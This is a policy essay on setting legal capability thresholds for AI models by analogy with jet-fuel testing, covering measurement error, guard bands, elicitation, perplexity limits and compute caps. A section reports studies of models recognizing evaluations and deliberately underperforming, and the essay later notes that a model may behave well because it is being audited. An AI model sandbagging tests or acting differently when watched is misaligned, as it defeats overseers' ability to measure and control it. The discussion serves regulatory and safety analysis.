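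To measure the freezing point of jet fuel, a technician cools a sample until wax crystals appear, then warms it and records the temperature at which the last crystal disappears. In 2010 Rickard gave this manual method's repeatability as 1.5 °C and its reproducibility as 2.5 °C. An automated method that detects the crystals optically was more precise, at 0.5 °C and 0.8 °C. Such figures hold only for the range in which laboratories have checked them. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Freezing Point of Aviation Fuels* (2025) limits the manual method's precision figures to results between −65.1 °C and −34 °C.

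ASTM makes no allowance for measurement error in D1655. A batch of Jet A-1 that measures −46 °C fails and one that measures −47 °C passes, although the failed batch could easily have the lower true freezing point. The industry can accept this rule because pilots keep the fuel in the tanks more than 3 °C above the specified freezing point, a safety margin slightly larger than the manual method's reproducibility.

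Buyers and sellers who want a more careful rule can write one into their contract. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Utilization of Test Data to Determine Conformance with Specifications* (2024), known as D3244, sets out a procedure for two laboratories that disagree. Both must already have shown that they can run the test properly. Before testing, the parties also agree on the probability that fuel exactly at the limit will pass. ASTM Standardization News (2012) gives the recommended probabilities as 5% for a critical property and 95% for a noncritical one. At 50%, buyer and seller share the risk equally.

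Suppose the refinery measures −48.0 °C and the airport measures −46.5 °C, both by the manual method. The results differ by less than the method's reproducibility of 2.5 °C, so the parties average them and get −47.25 °C. If the difference had been larger, they would have discarded both results and tested again. A reproducibility of 2.5 °C implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 °C for one result and 0.64 °C for the average of two. At a probability of 5%, the average must be at least 1.645 × 0.64 ≈ 1.05 °C colder than the limit, or about −48 °C, so the fuel fails, though it would pass at 50% or 95%.

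### What is known about the error of AI tests

Few AI tests come with either figure, but researchers have begun to publish the data needed to estimate repeatability. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran one model 23 times through LiveMCPBench, a 95-task test of how well models use software tools. They changed nothing between runs, yet the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The standard deviation was 5.4 percentage points, which gives a repeatability of about 15 points (2.77 × 5.4) by the fuel industry's definition. If a law set its limit at 70% on this test, whether the model exceeded it would depend on which run the developer submitted.

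Much of the trouble came from the grading, because LiveMCPBench uses another AI model as a judge and the judge's standards shifted from run to run. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that an AI judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's answers.

Repeating a test doesn't help if the grading is wrong in the same way each time. When human experts checked 496 tasks from four families of tool-use benchmarks, Vaghasiya and colleagues found that the automatic verdict was wrong on 18.5% of them. Some graders failed models that had done the task by an unexpected route, and others passed models that had not done it at all. The experts needed about 11 minutes per task, so a regulator could have people check a few hundred results near a limit.

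Some tests give much more consistent scores. In *DERELAB* (2026), eight models each took 20 freshly generated versions of a reasoning test. About 95% of the variation in scores came from stable differences between models and test conditions, and little came from the particular draw of questions. However, the puzzles were easy, and chance can affect the result at many more points in a test of whether an agent can take over a network.

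Much less is known about reproducibility, because independent teams seldom run the same test on the same model. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organization had reported a score. Where several had, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of the comparisons. The reason is often impossible to find, because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the settings used to generate the answers.

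ASTM gets its figures by sending the same material to many laboratories. A regulator could likewise send many laboratories copies of the same model and the same set of tasks before it puts any limit into law.

### A score of 46% against a limit of 50%

Suppose a law covers any model that can complete at least 50% of the tasks of a certain kind. Testers give a model 200 such tasks and it completes 92, or 46%. Another 200 tasks of the same kind might have suited it better or worse. If the tasks are independent of each other, the standard error of the score is

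√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.46 × 0.54 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

The testers add 1.645 standard errors to the score to get an upper bound on the model's true success rate with 95% confidence. That gives 46 + 5.8 ≈ 52%, so the test hasn't shown that the model is below the limit. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would score 46% or less about one time in seven.

The law therefore needs a decision rule, which ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) define as a rule for taking measurement uncertainty into account. ILAC is the international association of the bodies that accredit laboratories. The simplest rule compares the score with the limit and ignores the uncertainty, as D1655 does. The alternative is a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the highest score that testers accept as below it. With 200 tasks, 95% confidence requires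 a band about six points wide, so only a model that scores 44% or less counts as below the limit. With 2,000 tasks, the band shrinks to about two points, so a score of 48% is low enough.

A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. ILAC gives the example of anti-doping laboratories, which report a violation only if the result exceeds the permitted level by 1.645 times the largest uncertainty allowed. Police likewise need to be highly confident that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket. An AI law with this kind of guard band would cover a model only if it scored 56% or more on the 200 tasks.

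The table shows how often each rule would misclassify two models, one with a true score four points above the limit and the other four points below.

| Decision rule, with 200 tasks | Misses a model whose true rate is 54% | Covers a model whose true rate is 46% |
|---|---|---|
| Covered at 50% or more | 11% of the time | 14% |
| Covered unless it scores 44% or less | Under 1% | 69% |
| Covered only at 56% or more | 69% | Under 1% |

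When the law fails to cover a dangerous model, the public bears the harm. When it covers a model that is really below the limit, the developer pays for unnecessary safeguards, and its customers may lose some useful functions. The anti-doping rule protects the athlete because a false accusation can end a career. A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold has broken no law, so it has a weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt. A threshold for help with biological weapons looks like what D3244 calls a critical property, for which the buyer needs a high degree of assurance.

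The position of the guard band also affects how well developers test. If the band is below the limit, the developer of the 46% model has good reason to pay for a longer test, because using 2,000 tasks would cut the model's chance of being wrongly covered from 69% to about 3%. If the band is above the limit, a developer whose model is just over the limit would prefer a short, noisy test, which gives the model a better chance of avoiding coverage.

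A law could also allow more than two verdicts. ILAC describes a scheme in which results inside the guard band count as a "conditional pass" or a "conditional fail". For AI, a conditional result could require a longer test, with temporary safeguards until it is finished. The legislature or regulator should set the decision rule before the test, since the same 46% can lead to different verdicts under different rules.

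These figures are optimistic, because real tasks are seldom independent. If 20 of them involve the same piece of software, a model that can use it may solve them all. *evalci* (2026), which describes a tool for calculating such errors, cites work showing that the correct standard error can be more than three times the simple one. If it were three times as large, 200 tasks would give only as much precision as about 22 independent ones, and a model would have to score about 33% or less to count as below the limit. The simple formula also leaves out unreliable grading. For LiveMCPBench it gives a standard error of 4.7 points, which is meant to account for the chance selection of tasks. The 23 repeated runs varied by more than that, although they all used the same tasks.

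### How much better testing raises the score

A regulator can reduce sampling error by testing the model on more tasks. But if the model lacks the right tools, testing it on 2,000 tasks would only measure more precisely how it performs without them. The elicitation gap, which is the difference between what a model shows in a test and what it could do with better elicitation, can be far larger than six points.

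A model's measured score depends on the prompt and tools it is given. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues raised a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% correct on arithmetic problems by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step". In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo fixed 1.3% of a set of real software problems when it was shown some relevant files and had to write its answer at once, and 12.5% when a scaffold let it search, edit and run the code.

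More computation raises a model's score even when the prompt stays the same. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that its o1 model solved 74% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition with one attempt at each, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. Further training can also raise the score. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports that training Google's PaLM further on scientific and mathematical text raised its score on another set of competition problems from 8.8% to 33.6%.

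Researchers chose to publish these successes, so the typical gain is probably smaller. Developers have also built some of the tricks into their products. Current models reason step by step by default, so a tester now gains little by asking them to. But large gains were still possible in 2026, when using ten times as many tokens improved results on the UK institute's cyber range by up to 59%.

The gains are also cheap. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed such methods and found that most improved results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. An attacker who could never afford to train a frontier model may well be able to afford these methods. A gain of ten points, modest by these standards, would take the model in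 the example from 46% to 56%.

The minimum effort in the law's test method therefore has to cover tokens, repeated attempts, fine-tuning and the time a skilled team spends on the model. Writing such a method involves a trade-off that fuel chemists mostly avoid. If the method fixes every detail, two laboratories will probably agree, but both may miss what a clever user could get the model to do. Letting testers try anything will bring them closer to the model's real ability, but their results will then depend on their skill.

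I expect a sensible law to use the fixed procedure to compare models and the open-ended test to decide whether a model is below the limit.

 

The regulator could also add a second guard band for elicitation. To set its width, it could ask an outside team to retest models released a year earlier with the best current methods and measure how much their scores had risen. If the usual rise were ten points, a new model would have to score no more than about 34% on the 200 tasks to count as under the limit, which allows ten points for elicitation and six for chance. The estimate would be rough, since next year's methods may help more than last year's did, but it would still be better than allowing no margin for elicitation.

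### A developer who gains from a low score

A refiner wants its fuel to pass, while a developer near the limit can gain from weak elicitation. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat two conflicting results as D3244 does. D3244 averages them because a fuel laboratory is about as likely to get a result that is too high as one that is too low. Elicitation errors mostly make scores too low, because poor tools can easily make a capable model fail, but good tools can't make a model take over a network if it lacks the ability. If the developer gets 40% and an independent team gets 58% on the same tasks, the average of 49% is below the limit and almost meaningless. The higher result is better evidence, provided that the grading is right and the model hadn't seen the answers in training.

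Using the highest score would tend to overstate a model's capability, because luck alone produces some high scores. The best of the 23 runs on LiveMCPBench was more than seven points above the average. It would be fairer to take the most successful method that any team found, run it again on new tasks, and use that result.

Developers also have a reason to seek high scores, because they want customers to know how good their models are. If a company advertises a coding score from a setup with many attempts and a polished scaffold, but submits a hacking score from one attempt with basic tools, the regulator should ask it to rerun the hacking test with the better setup.

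### Models that recognize a test

Even an honest developer with a skilled team may get a score that is too low, because the model may behave differently in a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Those models are now more than a year old.

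Recognizing a test does no harm in itself, but some models have also underperformed on purpose. Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, found that several models deliberately did worse at arithmetic when they had learned that a high score would have consequences for them. The experiments were artificial and don't show how often this happens in real evaluations, but because of them testers can't assume it never happens.

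The statistics in the worked example assume that a model fails a task because it can't do it. A model with a true success rate of 51% would score 46% if it deliberately failed one in ten of the tasks it could solve. Testing it on more tasks would make the testers more confident in this underestimate.

Testers can partly check for hidden abilities by fine-tuning the model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability and then tried to recover it. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations of the task was often enough to recover it, but a model that hid an ability without being trained to might respond differently. Testers also need people who can demonstrate the task, and such people become harder to find as models overtake the experts.

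Regulators should therefore treat high and low scores differently. A correctly graded high score shows that the model has the ability, while a low score shows only that these testers did not bring it out. A regulator should accept a "below the limit" verdict only with supporting evidence, such as results after fine-tuning and a check for signs that the model was holding back. Without that evidence the verdict should be "undetermined", and the law has to specify what happens then. Anthropic was in this position in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it applied the stronger safeguards.

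### Fixed limits and moving ones

A fixed limit on general ability doesn't stay far above the best models for long. At METR's estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the time until models reach a given multiple of today's time horizon is

months = 3.6 × log₂(multiple)

Models would reach a limit set at four times today's horizon, or 108 hours, in about seven months. Even a limit at ten times today's horizon would last only a year, and the law would still have to pass and take effect in that time. The trend may slow, but a legislature that counted on this would also be relying on a forecast.

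A limit can still be right when many models reach it. If the danger begins at 108 hours, the law should cover every model that reaches 108 hours, even when there are hundreds. Covering that many models strains the regulator's budget and may be a reason to make the duties cheaper, but the number isn't evidence that the models have become safe.

A relative limit, such as the EU's comparison with the most advanced models, keeps the number of covered models small without requiring a forecast. Suppose a law covered every model with at least half the time horizon of the current leader. If rivals kept improving at the present pace, a leading model would drop out of the law 3.6 months after they overtook it. If the threshold were a tenth, the model would drop out after about a year.

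Relative limits are also harder to apply. Testers have to measure two models instead of one, and both scores are uncertain. With 200 separate tasks for each model, the guard band grows from about six points to eight. The regulator must also decide whether the comparison includes models that companies use internally and haven't released. Outsiders can't work out where the limit is if these models count, but the limit may lag well behind what the leading companies can do if they don't. A developer's duties would also depend partly on its competitors, since one company's new release could free another company's model from regulation.

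A fixed limit suits known dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, but it still needs regular reviews based on evidence about the danger. Better screening of DNA orders might justify a higher limit, much as Boeing's temperature estimates justified −47 °C, but a new record by a rival model would not justify one.

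## Applying the definition to a training run before the model exists

A refinery tests its fuel before shipping it, so a failed batch wastes some kerosene but never reaches an aircraft. If a law required tests of AI models only when training ended, thieves could already copy the finished parameters, and the developer's staff could already set the model to work on its successor. A rule on training therefore has to apply earlier and rely on an estimate of abilities that no test can yet measure.

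Developers can make such estimates at several points. Before a run, they know how much compute they plan to use, and they can extrapolate from smaller runs. During the run, they can test unfinished copies and track the pretraining loss. When training ends, they can test the finished model before their own staff use it. An early estimate leaves more time to stop the run but is less informative about the model.

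### Forecasts from smaller runs

Planned compute is the earliest figure, and Anthropic's efficient models of 2026 have already shown how poorly it predicts ability. A developer can do better by training a series of small models with the new method and projecting the results to full size. The projection usually concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as compute grows:

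L(C) = E + k × C^(−b)

C is the training compute, and E is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, because some text is unpredictable. The developer chooses E, k and b to fit the small runs.

Suppose one small run gives a loss of 0.90, and a second with ten times the compute gives 0.86. If the floor is 0.50, the part above the floor shrank by a tenth, from 0.40 to 0.36. A full run with 10,000 times the compute of the second run should then reach 0.50 + 0.36 × 0.9^4 ≈ 0.74. But if the floor is 0.70, the part above it shrank by a fifth, from 0.20 to 0.16, and the forecast is 0.70 + 0.16 × 0.8^4 ≈ 0.77. A third small run with ten times the compute of the second would barely help, because the two curves differ by only 0.004 at that point. The developer needs many careful runs to tell the curves apart.

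Forecasts of loss can still be very good. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It also forecast the model's results on short programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest ones. On one reasoning test, larger models had done steadily worse, but GPT-4 did well.

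A law about hacking or biology requires forecasting a model's abilities, which is harder than forecasting its loss. In an attack with 50 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack 0.5% of the time (0.9^50), and one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 61% of the time. The improvement per step may be gradual and predictable, but testers who record only completed attacks see almost no successes and then a jump. If a small model fails all 200 attempts, they have no trend to extend.

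Forecasters can also extend the trend in past models' scores. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes a method for predicting a model's general rating from its release date and then its benchmark score from that rating, with separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation. Such a forecast applies to models released around a given date, but a regulator has to decide about one training run.

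Trends also change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date and checked each against later models. On three of the four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so forecasts that extended the older line would have been too low. Even with hindsight, several other curves fitted nearly as well, so the researchers could not determine a precise growth rate.

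A regulator can use forecasts to decide which runs to ask about, but they are too weak to show that a model will stay below a limit. Developers also have a motive to forecast low. The regulator could require a written forecast before each large run, compare it with the result, and demand a wider guard band from developers whose forecasts are repeatedly too low.

### Tests on an unfinished model

During training, developers regularly save a copy of the model's parameters, called a checkpoint. Testers can examine a checkpoint like any other model, but one fresh from pretraining only continues text. It needs some post-training before it can follow instructions or use tools on a cyber range.

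The timing also matters because developers usually make smaller adjustments to the parameters toward the end of a run, which improves the model. A checkpoint from the middle therefore looks worse than a finished model trained on the same amount of text. For a fair test, the developer has to copy the checkpoint, finish training the copy as if the run were ending, and post-train it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that some companies' safety frameworks specify when to run capability tests and tie the results to development decisions. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required tests each time effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, even during a run. On that schedule, a run of just under 10^26 operations might have its last test at 2.5 × 10^25, with nearly three quarters of the training left.

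If a checkpoint scores above the limit, the regulator has good evidence and can act while the run is still going. A low score is weak evidence about the finished model, because the rest of pretraining and all of the reinforcement learning are still to come. Developers could also save and test checkpoints during reinforcement learning, and those tests may matter more for models that gain much of their ability at that stage.

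### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Loss is far cheaper to measure than hacking skill. The tester runs the model over some held-out text, notes the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next, and averages:

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 40% has a loss of about 0.92 and a perplexity of 2.5, which is equivalent to a random choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Loss is also called log-perplexity.

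In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by this number and base shared safety standards on it. He starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression. A program can store a token in about −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so a model that predicts text better can also store it in less space. Pachocki thinks that most AI methods only make use of the intelligence that comes from training a better compressor.

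机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the debate, lists the practical advantages he sees. A single number represents broad ability and doesn't hit a ceiling the way benchmarks do. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it might indicate abilities that nobody has tested for. This last advantage would help fill the main gap in a trigger based only on capability.

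Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a stated milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but did not know what they would be.

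OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea, and Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for limits, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself named: different companies' numbers are hard to compare, loss is only distantly related to tests for particular dangers, it doesn't capture progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

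### The bend in OpenAI's curve

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to 13 of these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio between four and ten.

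The steeper line makes the proposal urgent. GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November had 0.732. If loss falls by 0.156 a year, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four months. At the old rate, reaching those two levels would take about a year and a half and more than two years, respectively.

The bend may owe more to OpenAI's history than to a general change in AI. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the bend might be an artifact of measurement. The blog *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts that but notes that OpenAI admits to using only a small amount of held-out text.

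Anthropic's losses give some support to gw's explanation. 机器之心 reports that they fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in June 2024, or about 0.027 a year. Between April and November 2026 they fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year, with the last figure coming from the company's strongest internal model. So Anthropic's loss has also been falling faster, but it has sped up much less than OpenAI's.

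Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news story, adds that the Epoch index and METR's own index show no matching bend. METR's researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length. Using those tokens better would raise benchmark scores while barely changing the loss. If this hypothesis is right, the same 0.03 drop in loss corresponds to different gains in ability in different years, so a legislature can't use a fixed formula to convert loss into ability.

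### Loss per token and bits per byte

OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) warns that readers can compare only the slopes. OpenAI's figures run from about 0.7 to above 0.9 and Anthropic's from about 0.2 to 0.3, but this doesn't mean that Anthropic's models predict text three times as well.

The companies also split text into tokens differently. A model that treats "unpredictable" as a single token has to predict the whole word at once, but if another model splits it into three, the last piece is easy to predict after the first two. The second model makes more predictions, but easier ones, so its average loss per token is lower even if it is no better at predicting English. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) points out that models of identical capacity can differ in loss for this reason.

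Davidmanheim noted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A limit on loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. OpenAI employees replied that they had made no specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy.

The usual adjustment is to spread the total over the bytes of the text, which are the same for every model:

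bits per byte = (loss per token / ln 2) × (tokens / bytes)

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts natural logarithms to bits. The table applies the formula to two invented models given the same million bytes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250,000 | 350,000 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Bits per token | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Bits per byte | 0.325 | 0.353 |

Model B has the lower loss per token, but Model A predicts the text better. A rule against losses below 0.80 per token would therefore prohibit Model B and allow Model A, even though Model A is the stronger predictor.

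The same problem can arise within one company. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published series may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which generally means fewer tokens that are each harder to predict, so part of the flat stretch before 2026 could be an artifact of the change.

Bits per byte also depends on the text. Code is more predictable than conversation, and a Chinese character usually takes three bytes where an English letter takes one. A law would have to name a common text, specify how much of it a model may read before each guess, and keep it out of everyone's training data. OpenAI and Anthropic both used private code, which helps keep the text secret but doesn't give a regulator one test to run on both companies' models.

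### A limit at 0.89

Kaplan answered Pachocki on December 4, 2026. He praised loss as a research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. The first is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. The table combines OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, as 机器之心 reports them, and adds a limit that forbids any loss below 0.89.

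| Model | Loss | Index | Under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |

The limit stops GPT-4.5 and allows o3, which scores 12 points higher. Moving the limit doesn't help, because any limit strict enough to stop o3 also stops GPT-4.5. To stop o3 but allow GPT-4o, the limit would have to fall between their losses, which differ by only about 0.002. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, all have a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

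Don't Worry About the Vase interprets OpenAI's data in a similar way. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they came almost three years apart. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would probably have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

The comparison slightly understates how useful loss is. GPT-4.5 scored 137 as OpenAI released it, without the heavy reinforcement learning that produced o3. With the same reinforcement learning, it might well have scored higher than o3. Loss may be a better measure of what a developer could make of a pretrained model than of what the model can do now. That is useful to know before reinforcement learning starts, but it is still no reason for a law to exempt o3 from testing.

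### Raising the loss on purpose

The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a developer can make the loss worse without making the product worse. 机器之心 lists several of his examples. The developer can change how it shrinks the model's updates at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or train on text formatted differently from the test. It could also switch to a method such as text diffusion, which does not work by predicting the next token. After reinforcement learning, the model may be just as capable as it would have been without the change.

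Larsen and colleagues give a simpler case, a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one token in 500 contains a Z, and the model gives each such token a probability of e^(−50). Those tokens add 50/500 = 0.1 to the average loss, raising it from 0.80 to 0.90, though customers would barely notice the difference.

Customers don't choose a model for its low loss, so a developer loses almost no sales through this kind of gaming. Kaplan argues that a company can lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about its results, and that auditors have a better chance of catching a lie. The argument is weaker for skills that bring in few sales, such as helping with biological weapons.

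Davidmanheim thought loss was harder to game than most plausible measures, but accepted that deliberately sabotaging it on a known text would be trivial. A regulator could make sabotage harder by keeping the text secret and by briefly training a copy of the model on similar text before measuring. If the loss drops sharply after a little training, the original high loss probably understated the model's capability. This extra training is again a form of elicitation, and it gives up some of the simplicity that made loss attractive.

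### The push toward reinforcement learning

The third drawback is that the limit could push developers toward a method Kaplan thinks is riskier. If they could no longer improve pretraining, he expects them to take smaller pretrained models and apply much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which models earn rewards, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to earn it in ways nobody wanted. Flawed environments have contributed to some recent incidents.

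Kaplan's evidence for the safety of stronger pretraining comes from four models that Anthropic put through post-training at about the same time. An automated audit scored their misaligned behavior, with lower scores better:

- Claude Haiku 5.5: 3.19
- Claude Sonnet 5.5: 3.10
- Claude Opus 5.5: 2.79
- Claude Fable 5.2: 2.67

The larger models behaved better. But there are only four of them, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at detecting tests, so it may have behaved well because it was being audited. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

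Pachocki, by contrast, expects current methods of auditing models to get worse as loss falls, and models to become more aware of tests. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning see less. Kaplan accepts this but replies that better pretraining also improves the models that do the monitoring.

Comparing equally capable models trained with different mixtures of pretraining and reinforcement learning would show which stage is more dangerous, but nobody has done this. Until someone does, a limit on only one stage might target the less dangerous one. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track general ability after training, the ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

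### Tests before the developer's own staff use the model

A test at the end of training is the closest equivalent to a refinery's batch test, because the model is complete and testers can measure its hacking or biology capabilities directly. But by then the developer has already spent most of the money, and so has a strong interest in the result. The parameters are also worth stealing by that point, so good security has to be in place before the test.

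Applying this test at public release would be too late. Anthropic had three unreleased models in the second half of 2026. The September model scored 181.8 on the company's index, and the November model, the strongest in use inside the company, scored 186.3. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released by early December, scored 179.4. A rule that applied only at release would have covered none of the three unreleased models while employees were using them.

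Such a rule must also define "use". Developers try out checkpoints throughout training, and testing is a kind of use. A workable definition might be that use begins when staff give the model real research or engineering work. Outsiders can't see when that happens, which is one reason Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators, independent testers with access similar to an employee's.

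### Limiting models or limiting research

Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Davidmanheim's post, objected to limits on model capability in general. A company that may not train a stronger model can keep improving its training methods. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then after a one-year halt the company's next run would get six times as much from each operation, and capability would jump. Stein-Perlman also warned that the halt might end suddenly if China stole the accumulated methods. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic raised a similar worry about limits on pretraining.

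Stein-Perlman's preferred alternative is a cap on the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how it might work. Each company logs the chip-hours and purpose of every job on its chips and publishes the totals, which an independent auditor checks. The company moves compute from capabilities research to serving customers or safety work. In their example, the share for capabilities falls from 66% to 20%. They think their basic audit would not withstand determined cheating, but that further measures could keep the error to about 6%.

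In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think a year is probably too little and would use the time to put stronger rules in place.

A compute cap needs its own definition. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want one that slows progress when companies obey it, still works when they try to relabel their work, and lets reasonable experts agree on most cases. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three conditions, but it would leave no room for safety research. They propose a narrower definition that errs toward counting too much. This definition of regulated AI began with a similar problem, except that it had to classify a company's models instead of its work.

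Stein-Perlman's second choice is a deployment delay, under which a company may train a new model but must wait before using it for AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 60 to 90 days. If each generation takes six months to build, a 75-day wait lengthens the cycle by up to about 40%, depending on how much work the staff can do with the previous model. The delay also gives evaluators time to test the real model, so Kaplan would combine it with his measurements. Amodei announced separately that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

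Pachocki, who supports capability limits, answers that a limit based on perplexity works however much of the development AI has automated. A compute cap weakens as methods improve. Cutting the share of compute spent on capabilities from 66% to 15% leaves less than a quarter of the compute for that work, and if efficiency grew sixfold a year, better methods would make up the difference in about ten months. The cap would also slow those improvements, because finding them takes experiments that use compute, but nobody knows by how much. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, also preferred perplexity to compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

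The objection is also weaker against a trigger than against a ban, because a trigger creates no pause in training during which better methods accumulate. Larsen and colleagues, who favor compute caps, still think a simple perplexity limit would be better than nothing and could form part of a larger scheme.

Stein-Perlman also doubted that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. Pachocki's milestone is supposed to supply that evidence, but he gave only an example of a milestone. A compute cap has the same problem, because someone must eventually decide when to lift it.

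## Re-testing when a model changes after it was measured

Jet fuel also changes after certification, but it usually degrades, and in known ways that routine checks detect. AI models mostly change because someone wants them to do more, whether the developer, a customer or a stranger with a downloaded copy, and the change may strengthen an ability that testers found to be weak. The comparison with fuel fails most here, because a correct test result for a model can be out of date within days.

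A model's parameters are also called its weights, and an open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download them. Only some of the changes in the table alter the weights.

| Change | What it involves | New weights? | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A little more training on selected examples | Yes | The developer, anyone with a copy, and some customers through the developer's service |
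| Reinforcement learning | Practice on tasks that earn rewards | Yes | The developer, or a well-equipped group with a copy |
| Distillation | Another model learns from this one's outputs | Only in the other model | Anyone who can send enough queries |
| New scaffold | Better tools, memory or division of the work | No | Anyone who builds a product on the model |
| More computation per answer | Longer reasoning or more attempts | No | Any user who can pay for it |

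### More training after the test

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its staff tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. They then gave it a web browser and trained it on biology problems with reinforcement learning. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing time.

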